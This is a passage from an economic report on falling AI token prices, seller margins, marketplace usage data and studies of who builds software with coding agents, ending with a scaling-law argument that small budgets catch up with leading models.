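Even 30% is a high estimate for an agent, because better drafting lowers only the cost of generating output. OpenAI also doesn't say when it made the improvements, so Luna's launch price may already have reflected some of them.

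Other gains could fill part of the gap. OpenAI writes that better load balancing, which spreads requests more evenly over its chips, "dramatically reduced" costs, but it gives no figure. DeepSeek sped up V4's serving by a factor of 1.50 to 1.73 with software that lets chips exchange data while they compute. To close the gap, OpenAI would have needed slightly more than two further improvements of 1.73 times each.

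Some of the savings OpenAI mentions come from using fewer tokens per job. GPT-5.6 takes a more direct path through a task, and the harness limits most tool results to 10,000 tokens and loads tool descriptions only when the model needs them. Each token still costs as much to process as before, so these changes can't explain a lower price per token.

The pattern of the cuts is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation. On the same day, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. Savings shared by all three models could cover Terra's cut, but they can't explain why the cuts differ so much. OpenAI also cut Luna's input, cached input and output prices by exactly the same percentage, though better drafting helps only with output. That looks more like a decision about Luna's market position.

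Luna's launch price was high for a small model. At $1 for input and $6 for output, it cost more than OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's cheapest model at the time, Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost $1 and $5. DeepSeek V4 Flash was far cheaper than any of them. Willison noted on the day of the price cut that Luna was now cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and he moved one of his sites from the Google model to Luna.

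The chip-hour calculation gives a rough idea of how much room OpenAI had. The table shows how many tokens a second a chip must generate for output sales to cover the chip's rent. The second rent is a recent median for the newest chips, which also generate tokens faster.

| Luna's output price per million tokens | Break-even speed at $3 an hour | Break-even speed at $5.45 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $6.00 (June) | 139 | 252 |
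| $1.20 (30 July) | 694 | 1,262 |
| $0.50 (GPT-6 Luna, September) | 1,667 | 3,028 |

DeepSeek's chips each generated 1,850 tokens a second in early 2025. At that speed and a rent of $3 an hour per chip, Luna's launch price would have been 13 times the cost of renting the chip, and its July price almost three times. Even GPT-6 Luna's price would just cover the rent. OpenAI doesn't publish Luna's size. The margin would be thinner if Luna needed much more computing power than DeepSeek's R1, but a small model introduced 18 months later is more likely to need less.

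A high launch margin, strong competition and efficiency gains are therefore enough to explain the cut. OpenAI could still be selling below cost, but it more than halved Luna's output price again in September and called the new prices permanent, which would be strange if it was already losing money on every request.

### What disclosures and accounts say about margins

In early 2025, DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips to serve its models for one day would have cost $87,072, at $2 per chip-hour. If it had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027, or 6.5 times as much. Its actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. The estimate also leaves out training and staff costs, but it shows that R1's price could cover its serving costs several times over.

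DeepSeek's R1 launched at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% below the $15 OpenAI charged for its o1 reasoning model. In a study of token prices, Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. DeepSeek's figures support the claim that R1 was profitable to serve, but they don't show what OpenAI spent to serve o1, which may have needed much more compute.

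DeepSeek's later prices are harder to interpret. At 5,300 tokens a second and $3 an hour in rent, V4 Flash's output would cost about $0.16 per million tokens. The April price of $0.28 would therefore cover the rent only if the chips were busy more than 56% of the time. The August increase and the surcharge for busy hours suggest that DeepSeek was short of chips, but the April price may also have been a temporary offer to attract customers.

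Competing hosts' prices are a further check, if competition keeps them close to the cost of serving, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed. But hosts sell different services. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, says that US hosts such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3 only on servers in the United States and without keeping customers' data. A host can also run a lower-precision copy of a model, or spend investors' money to gain customers, so its price can be above or below the cost of serving the original well.

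Chips became more expensive to rent, so cheaper rent doesn't explain the price cuts of 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median posted price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of this rise probably came from better chips joining the group. For chips from 2020 to 2023, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for the H100 and attributed it to a surge in demand, including for Claude Code and open-weight models. Sellers that cut prices while rents rose must have produced more tokens per chip or accepted lower margins, unless they had already secured chips at lower prices.

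Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is the best source on a large seller's costs. The table combines Sacra's figures from the filing with operating results from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The second-quarter compute figure is calculated from Sacra's ratio.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result |
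|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | $974 million profit |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | $567 million loss |

The compute figures cover more than serving customers, so Anthropic spent at most 58 cents per dollar of revenue on serving in the third quarter, and probably less. If revenue includes the share that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep from selling Claude, the true margin is smaller, but Anthropic's total sales still seem to exceed the cost of the computing behind them. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that the margin was already 40% in 2025, with $2.7 billion of serving costs on $4.5 billion of revenue.

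Anthropic blames the lower margin in the third quarter mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity. Price cuts had a much smaller effect. The company estimates that they lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or 3–4% of what revenue would otherwise have been. Nolan (2026) also reports slower growth in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, though revenue still rose by 47% in three months.

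A company can earn money on each token and still lose money overall. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Those costs include developing new models, so the loss doesn't show that OpenAI sold tokens for less than they cost to produce.

Long contracts for chips can also push prices down. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, while its compute spending in the third quarter ran at about $39 billion a year. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. A company that must pay for its chips anyway gains from any sale that covers the small extra cost of running them, so prices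 could fall well below the full cost of the chips if demand weakens. If demand exceeds supply, sellers have reason to charge more at busy times, as DeepSeek did.

### Do flat-rate subscriptions lose money?

Providers seem most likely to sell below cost through subscriptions, because the fee stays the same however much an agent does. Anthropic charges $20 a month for Claude Pro and $100 or $200 for Max. At posted API prices, $200 buys about 106 of the 40-call runs on Claude Fable 5.2, or five per working day. A subscriber who gets more runs than that from the $200 plan pays less than an API customer would.

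A customer who pays less than the posted price can still cover the cost of serving the model. If serving takes at most 58 cents of each dollar at posted prices, as it did on average across Anthropic's business in the third quarter, $200 covers the computing for at least 183 runs, or almost nine per working day. Light users also leave part of their allowance unused, which helps pay for heavy users.

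Agents make very heavy use easy. An agent that completed one such run every ten minutes, day and night, would use about $8,100 worth of tokens a month at posted prices. On the same 58-cent assumption, the computing could cost Anthropic as much as $4,700, more than 23 times the fee. A seller charging a flat rate near $200 could not sustain many customers like that, so it has to limit use. The subscriber complaints paddo described suggest that the limits do stop the heaviest users.

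Limits alone don't prove that a plan loses money. A seller that is short of chips would also ration a profitable subscription, because API customers might pay more for the same capacity. Anthropic's accounts don't show whether its subscriptions lose money either. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 21% of revenue. Usage-based sales brought in $26.3 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill of $18.8 billion, so they could have offset any subscription losses in the totals.

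Anthropic's business plans suggest that it doesn't want to offer unlimited agent use at a flat rate. Its self-service enterprise plan costs $20 per person per month, plus API rates for all model usage. Subscribers to other plans can pay for extra use once they reach their limit. Similarly, when OpenAI cut Luna's and Terra's API prices in July, it left subscription fees and allowances unchanged but made both models use fewer credits. A subscription with a usage allowance is close to a prepaid, discounted block of metered use, and the seller can change the discount without changing the advertised fee.

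## Marketplace records of what builders buy

Marketplaces that sell many companies' models record what buyers do when a model gets cheaper or a better one comes out. Company accounts show what sellers earn, but not these choices. Marketplace data show that builders switch models within weeks, and that spending kept rising in 2026 while the average price of a token fell. The data don't show that lower prices caused the extra spending.

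### What OpenRouter's records cover

OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models through one API. Buyers pay the developer's posted price plus a small fee, and they can change models by editing one line of code. OpenRouter also publishes how many tokens each model handles. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly volumes from 437 archived copies of the site. Weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026.

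About half of the tokens that OpenRouter categorizes by use go to programming, but the categorization is rough. According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a program labels about 0.25% of prompts and reads at most the first 1,000 characters of each. An agent's prompt usually opens with the harness's instructions, so the label may describe the harness better than the task.

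The records miss much of the market. Large firms with negotiated contracts mostly buy elsewhere, and use of AI developers' own products, such as ChatGPT, doesn't pass through OpenRouter. Fradkin (2025) adds in *Demand for LLMs* that some popular coding tools, such as Cursor, are also missing from OpenRouter's data. OpenRouter's customers are therefore the buyers who find it easiest to switch models. Zhang and colleagues expect large firms to switch more slowly, because they have to test each new model with their existing systems.

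### How quickly buyers move on

Zhang and colleagues followed 62 model versions that were in the top tenth for capability when they were released. Measured from four weeks after launch, the typical version lost half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year it had about 4% of its starting share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of the site's paid revenue in early 2025. Its price never changed, but it lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

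A leading model version's share of tokens halves in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play. Zhang and colleagues found no decline in translation during the first year.

Newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions take between a tenth and a third, depending on how close a substitute buyers consider them. The decline also happens within individual applications, so it doesn't come from old applications losing customers to new ones.

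Turnover may be even faster on the web-hosting company Vercel's AI Gateway, which, like OpenRouter, passes requests to many sellers. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, reports a half-life of six weeks there, with most traffic on models less than two months old. The two half-lives aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues measured shares of revenue and included only leading versions.

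A version's share can shrink much faster than its revenue when total revenue is growing. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, so versions still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than at the start. Some of that growth came because OpenRouter attracted business from elsewhere. If its revenue had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the same versions would have lost 67–78% of their revenue.

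### How capability and price affect a model's share

To separate the effects of capability and price, Zhang and colleagues estimated this equation from 11,004 weekly observations of 261 versions:

ln(version's share / share of the alternatives) = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + other factors

The alternatives are free models and small or unidentified ones. The other factors include the developer, the week and the model's speed. The test-based capability score is measured in standard deviations across all priced models.

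The estimate of θ is 2.74, so one more unit of capability multiplies a model's share by e^2.74, or about fifteen. The versions in the sample vary less in capability than priced models in general, so an increase of one standard deviation within the sample multiplies share by about nine. Capability matters most in programming, where θ is 3.0, and least in trivia, where it is 0.5.

The estimate of λ is 0.69, so a 1% higher price goes with a share about 0.7% lower. Taken literally, the two estimates imply that the seller of a model one unit more capable could charge 53 times as much and keep the same share. The estimate of λ also implies that a seller could raise its price by 10%, lose about 6% of its tokens and still bring in 3% more revenue. Any seller in that position should keep raising its price, so buyers probably respond to price more strongly than the estimate implies.

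The figure is probably low because expensive models have advantages that tests don't measure, such as reliability. Buyers pay more for these advantages, but the equation leaves them out, so price seems to matter less than it does. Economists deal with this by looking for an instrument, which is something that affects demand only by changing the price. Zhang and colleagues tried two main instruments, and neither worked.

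Zhang and colleagues first used DeepSeek's release of V3 and R1 at very low prices in January 2025 as an instrument for price, since it could have forced expensive rivals to cut their prices. But posted prices barely moved, so the instrument only measured how expensive each model already was. They confirmed this by repeating the test as if the release had happened in other eight-week periods. The instrument appeared strong in all 26 periods, and the price effect estimated from DeepSeek's period was in the middle of the range.

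The second instrument was the price the cheapest hosts charged for other developers' models of similar size, which should follow the cost of running such models. It helped predict which versions were expensive, but not when a given version's price would change. Larger models may also be better in ways the tests miss, so comparisons between models of different sizes still have the original problem.

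Other methods give higher values of λ. When sellers changed the price of an existing version, the resulting change in its share implied a λ of 0.87 (95% interval 0.36 to 1.49). Working backwards from sellers' profit margins gives 1.39 to 1.87, but this assumes that they set prices to maximize profit. Across all methods, the range is 0.69 to about 2, so the data don't show whether cutting one model's price raises or lowers the seller's revenue.

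*State of AI* reports that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, a tenth of the estimate by Zhang and colleagues. Its comparison doesn't hold capability constant, and since better models tend to cost more, this hides most of the effect of price.

### Cheap and expensive models side by side

*State of AI* also finds heavy use of both cheap and premium models. Vercel's coding traffic in July 2026 had the same split. DeepSeek handled almost a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than four fifths of the spending. Across all uses, Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as those from other providers. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide what kind of model a task needs and then choose on price among models of that kind.

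Fradkin looked at four popular applications, including the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, and found that each used a mix of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used in both coding tools, although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much for input and scored higher on a coding test. Fradkin infers that different models suit different purposes. But Cline has many users, so the mix could also arise if each person used only one model.

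*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses detailed OpenRouter data and finds that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. This fits with Fradkin's result if mainly large users mix models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* supports this explanation, reporting that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average. Vercel and OpenRouter both sell services that make it easy to switch models, so they have a reason to emphasize such findings, but the counts come from their traffic.

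### Switching or growth?

When a new model attracts heavy use, that use may come from other models or from work that people didn't previously give to any model. Fradkin compared three releases in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced some use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had no obvious effect on rival models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, quickly became more popular than similar models without reducing their use, which Fradkin interprets as market growth. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious loss elsewhere, but the model was free and rationed at the time.

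OpenRouter's data can't establish that the market as a whole grew, because a firm that switched from buying Gemini directly from Google to buying it through OpenRouter would look like new demand. The site's daily volume also grew about fivefold during the three months Fradkin studied, so purchases by new customers could easily have hidden a model's losses to its rivals.

Vercel's claim that demand for Kimi K3 in July 2026 was "new rather than diverted" has a similar weakness. Vercel's evidence is that use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly, which rules out much switching from those models but not from DeepSeek's or Anthropic's.

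A model's total usage can also stay stable while the teams using it change. When Claude Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, its daily volume on the gateway soon returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before.

### Prices and spending on Vercel's gateway

Vercel publishes monthly changes in tokens, spending and the average price paid per token. The table combines these changes into an index, with April set to 100. The figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) for May, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) for June and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) for July.

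| 2026 | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| May | 120 | 143 | 119 |
| June | 155 | 182 | 117 |
| July | 246 | 249 | 101 |

The price then fell quickly. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that it dropped 23.2% in August, to about 78% of April's level. In the October index, which Woolf quotes, the price is 43.3% of April's level and total spending is still increasing. If that figure is for September, the price fell by about 44% in one month. This estimate is approximate because Vercel sometimes revises earlier months.

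Much of the decline came from buyers choosing cheaper models. If teams had kept June's mix of models in July, the average price would hardly have moved. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% that month because 85% of its additional tokens went to GPT-5 Nano, a very cheap model. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30% from June to July, while another quarter paid at least 20% more.

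Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August but received only 14% of spending, so their tokens cost about an eighth as much as other models' tokens. By October, their share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). At August's prices, a move from 56% to 70% would lower the average price by 24%, a little over half of September's fall in the average price. The rest must have come from lower prices and from switching to cheaper models within each group.

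### Do cheaper tokens raise total spending?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper power found so many new uses. Some people expect the same of AI, with cheaper tokens leading to higher total spending. This Jevons paradox requires a strong response to price. If a 1% lower price raises the number of tokens by about ε%, then:

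total spending is proportional to price^(1 − ε)

Spending rises as the price falls only if ε is greater than 1. If the price halves, for example, spending rises only if buyers use more than twice as many tokens.

Zhang and colleagues' λ can't be used in place of ε, because it describes how buyers divide their use among models. If every seller halved its prices, each model's share might stay the same whether total use grew a lot or a little. *State of AI* reports "some evidence" of the paradox, but its own figure for how use responds to price suggests otherwise. If a 10% price cut raised use by only 0.7%, spending would fall by more than 9%.

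Vercel's figures are weak evidence of the paradox. The average price fell by more than half after April while spending rose, but spending had already grown 2.5-fold by July, when the price was the same as in April. Spending grew fastest in May, when the price went up. Most of the extra money that month went to expensive tokens. Anthropic received about three quarters of it, as its share of spending rose from 61% to 65%. DeepSeek's share of tokens jumped from under 1% to 17%, but it received only about 1% of spending.

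The later months fit the paradox better, but they don't establish it. For September's spending to match July's, the number of tokens had to grow by about 53% a month. It had grown by 59% in July. Growth at a similar pace would have kept spending up even if the lower price had no effect on how much teams used. Woolf's explanation is that models are improving faster than they are getting cheaper, which fits the continued spending on Anthropic's models. New customers, including new kinds of builder, could also have kept spending up.

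On OpenRouter, token use grew almost 14,000-fold in 32 months, while the average price paid per token fell by about 39%, based on the rate Zhang and colleagues estimate. If price alone had caused that growth, each 1% price cut would have raised use by about 19%, which isn't believable. Using their quality-adjusted price index, which fell much faster, lowers that figure to about 3%. But the index counts every improvement in models as a price cut, so it can't separate buyers' response to price from their response to quality.

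Data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, provide some evidence against the paradox. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. In August, the 1% of firms that spend the most on AI cut their spending per employee by almost 10%, to about $7,200 a month. That spending had risen earlier in the summer, by 14.1% in one month, according to The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*.

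The August fall may be smaller than it looks. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that late transactions had raised the July figure from about $7,400 to $8,000, and that the results could change again. If August's figure rises by the same proportion, the drop would be about 3%. Spending may also have fallen because many engineers take their holidays in August. One month of lower spending is weak evidence of how firms will respond to cheaper tokens in the longer term, especially since they need time to find new uses for them.

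Ramp's customers also buy differently from Vercel's. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp use open-weight or Chinese models, while open-weight models handled most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August. Although the first figure counts firms and the second counts tokens, the gap is wide enough that price could plausibly affect spending in one group and not the other.

### Data that could separate price from quality

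Fradkin notes that measuring how buyers respond to price requires price changes within a single model. The best candidate so far is OpenAI's price cut on 30 July, which made GPT-5.6 Luna 80% cheaper without changing the model. With daily records for each customer, a researcher could compare total spending on all models by Luna users and by similar customers who had no use for a small model. If Luna users' total spending rose faster, that would support the paradox. If they only moved work to Luna from other models, their total would fall.

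Other events would still interfere. DeepSeek improved V4 Flash the next day and raised its prices in mid-August, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol on 21 August. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual response to a change, so only about 40% of the response to Luna's new price would have occurred before the Sol cut.

DeepSeek charges twice as much for the same model during busy hours, which allows another comparison. A drop in use at the start of each busy period would show that buyers notice the price. But many may run the same work a few hours later, which would leave total use unchanged.

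A randomized discount would give the clearest answer. A marketplace could lower the price of every model for a random group of customers for several months and compare their spending with everyone else's. OpenRouter already charges less to customers who agree to share data about their prompts, so charging customers different prices is practical. However, those customers chose the discount and may differ from the rest in other ways. The researcher would also need to see what customers spent elsewhere, because spending they moved to the marketplace to get the discount would otherwise look like new spending.

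Such a study should use actual bills. Vercel and Databricks, a data company whose AI Index covers thousands of enterprises, both value every request at the posted price, so their spending figures miss negotiated discounts. Counting finished tasks would also help, because tokens are an unstable measure of work. At launch, Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Moonshot's earlier K2.5, so a builder who switched could use far more tokens without getting more done.

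## Studies of who can now build software

More people publish software than two years ago, and price is no longer much of an obstacle to starting a small project. It is harder to show that low prices caused the increase, because models also became much better at programming over the same period. A new builder also needs enough skill to direct an agent, an account with a seller that serves their country and accepts their payment, and some way to check and run the result, and cheaper tokens do little to meet these needs.

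### What $20 buys

At current prices, $20 pays for about 530 runs of the 40-call example on GPT-6 Luna or 35 on GPT-6.1 Sol. It paid for 8 runs on Claude Fable 5.1. In June, it paid for about 50 runs on GPT-5.6 Luna.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports the cost of reaching a fixed score on Aider, a benchmark of 225 coding exercises. The cheapest full run that solved at least 60% of them cost $186.50 in December 2024, about nine times a $20 budget. By August 2025, the cheapest such run cost $4.80, about a quarter of that budget.

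OpenAI gives a similar example in its builder's guide, using BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure facts on the web. GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% for $33.27, and three months later GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33. The first cost is 25 times the second, the same ratio as between the two models' posted prices after the July cut. The Luna figure may therefore include the cut, although OpenAI presents it as the cost at launch.

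For people who can't read code, checking it is now the expensive part of building software. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for a software engineer, $20 buys ten minutes of help.

### Experiments with beginners

Most experiments on "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and a model writes the code, are small. In *Feasibility of AI-Assisted Programming for End-User Development*, Weber (2025) asked industrial engineering students at a German university to use a chat assistant to build a web survey that would save its answers to a Google Sheet. Of the 33 students who reported back, 24 said they had built a working survey, most of them after at least two to three hours of work. Connecting the survey to the Google Sheet caused the most trouble.

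Only nine of the 33 students rated their coding skills as "none", and the study had no control group, so it can't show how many would have succeeded without AI. Motivation may also have mattered. Of the 21 master's students, who did the task for a grade and mostly in pairs, 18 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 12 bachelor's students, for whom it was optional.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes an educator with no software background who took an online course and then built an app for managing school trips. She wrote the specification in Romanian, and the model replied in Romanian. This single case shows that such a project is possible, but not how many people in her position would finish one.

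According to heise online's *What makes good vibe coders?*, researchers at ETH Zurich gave three vibe coding tasks to 100 students who had taken an introductory computer science course. Students with more computer science knowledge and better language skills did better, while those who used AI more often in everyday life did worse.

None of these studies varied the price or the model. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to separating their effects. The trial randomized 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm, including 2,556 "non-coders" from departments such as sales and marketing. Half of the non-coders got only Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and the other half could also use the larger Sonnet and Opus models. Everyone with AI access had $100 of credit for each three-and-a-half-hour block of programming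 tasks, and hidden tests graded the code.

The trial took place in August 2026, and its registry entry lists no results. Because the budget is the same and only the models differ, the trial can measure how much a more capable model helps someone who can't program. Testing whether a lower price would bring in people who would otherwise not try to build software would take a second trial, with the same model and different budgets.

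### What happens when non-programmers use agents

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding tool it studied. Its paper *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to infer the user's occupation from each transcript and to judge whether the session had succeeded. It counted a success as verified if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code.

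In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did 29% of the time. Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Users the model rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of all sessions, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. By this measure, an accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce is an expert. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, and other users did so in 5–7%.

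The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, so a session that goes badly may make its user look like a novice. The sample also leaves out people who never tried the tool or couldn't get it. Still, success rates rose in both occupational groups over the seven months, and the five-point gap between them stayed the same, so better models seem to have helped programmers and other people about equally.

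These sessions contain little direct evidence about people building autonomous systems. Testing code and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines together made up 5% of sessions. Most users had an agent make, repair or operate ordinary software. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity. Autonomous systems are most likely to appear in that excluded use.

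*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed roughly 160 people who vibe code and found that they most often built small scripts and automation. Of all respondents, 62.3% vibe coded for personal projects and 42.6% for work. Among the non-developers, 46.3% never code any other way.

Malo and colleagues report two larger surveys. Among 13,338 respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of programmers who described the software they build in-house, about 77% build small scripts, and 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor. In a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, 32% said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build what it needed in-house.

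Neither figure is specific to small firms, which have the most to gain from doing without a programmer. Hypha, one of the start-ups quoted in OpenAI's guide, says that Luna keeps 98% of GPT-5.5's accuracy at extracting information from documents for an eighteenth of the cost. This gives a start-up that already employs engineers a cheaper product, but such a firm could already build software.

### Counts of apps and code

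Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, cites counts of new apps on Apple's App Store by the research firm Sensor Tower. The number fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 235,800, up 84% on a year earlier. TweakTown (2026) reports about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026.

At that pace the year's total would pass one million and beat the 2016 record of 890,000 in Sensor Tower's data. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) puts the 2016 figure at over one million, so the new total might not be a record by that count.

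App counts don't show who made the apps. TechSpot (2026) attributes the surge in new apps mainly to people with little or no coding experience. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*, by a reviewer who receives many new apps, reports that experienced developers are releasing more often and that more newcomers are releasing a first app. The second account better fits the evidence that agents make existing developers much more productive.

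Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI tools affected the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180% and projects by 50%, but releases by only 30%. They infer that people still have to review and publish the code, and that these steps limit the increase in releases.

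They also found that the number of new apps rose in three of four software marketplaces and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either many of these apps are poor or users take time to find them, but the data don't show which.

Existing developers are also moving into unfamiliar areas. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) followed 5,346 GitHub developers. In the month they first used Claude Code, the average number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. The tool may not have caused the increase, since developers may adopt Claude Code because they are starting an ambitious project.

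The timing of the growth is the best clue about price and ability. Malo and colleagues tracked new packages (reusable pieces of code) on four public registries and found that growth sped up across all four after agents arrived. On PyPI, the registry for Python, yearly growth slowed from 26% before ChatGPT to 1% between December 2022 and January 2025, then rose to 23% after the first preview of Claude Code in February 2025. On crates.io, the registry for Rust, it went from 39% to 19% to 123% over the same periods.

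The price of a fixed level of capability was already falling very fast in 2023 and 2024, yet growth slowed on three of the four registries, which suggests that cheap tokens alone were not enough to cause the surge. The surge started when models could carry out many steps on their own, which suggests that ability mattered more. Price may still have mattered in combination with ability, since an agent uses so many tokens that few people could have afforded one at 2023 prices. Malo and colleagues also warn that spam and changes in registry rules may have affected the counts. In addition, the growth doesn't begin exactly in February on every registry.

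### Countries, incomes and account rules

People in rich countries use AI much more than people in poor ones. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's use of Claude.ai with its working-age population. Use was 4.6 times what would be expected for a population of that size in Singapore, 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. Anthropic also found that countries with 1% higher income per person tended to have 0.7% higher use per person. By that relationship, a country with ten times the income per person of another would use Claude about five times as much per person.

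The gap between countries in use per person isn't closing. According to Anthropic (2026), the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the total of per-person use in its March report, up from 45%. If price were the main barrier, falling prices should have narrowed the gap, because a token costs the same number of dollars everywhere and price cuts should help most where incomes are lowest.

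However, this is a weak test. The figures cover only one company's products, so they leave out someone in Lagos who builds with DeepSeek, for example. They also mostly reflect uses other than coding and predate the large price cuts of mid-2026. GitHub's data look more even. In the first quarter of 2026, activity grew in 99% of the 184 economies that Malo and colleagues examined, though a country growing from a very low base is still far behind.

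How people use AI also varies with income. Anthropic (2026) finds that the share of use for coursework is highest in the poorest countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, also finds heavy use for learning in low-income countries and suggests that the effect on global inequality may depend on how well models work in different languages. Students who learn to program with AI may become builders later, but usage data can't show that yet.

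Account rules can also exclude people, whatever they are willing to pay. The US directive of June 2026 left every customer without Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. iPhone apps also normally have to pass Apple's review. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Powered Vibe Coding Overwhelms Apple's App Store Review Process* (2026) reports that the surge in submissions delayed approvals by up to 30 days.

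### Will buyers with small budgets catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models built or run on a small fixed budget will approach the best ones, even if the leading companies keep increasing their spending exponentially. Their argument starts from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to the computation used to train it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better:

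L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and 1.7 is the lowest loss any amount of computation can reach. A tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each further tenfold increase reduces the loss by less than the one before.

The model has three growth rates. Hardware gives 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Everyone benefits from both, so the effective computation that a fixed budget buys grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, for a total of about 14-fold. If both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations, the gap in loss after t years is:

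gap(t) = 1070 × [(3.9^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)]

The table applies this equation. The small developer's budget is $1,000 throughout.

| Years | Leader's training budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by year ten. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap peaks after about ten years.

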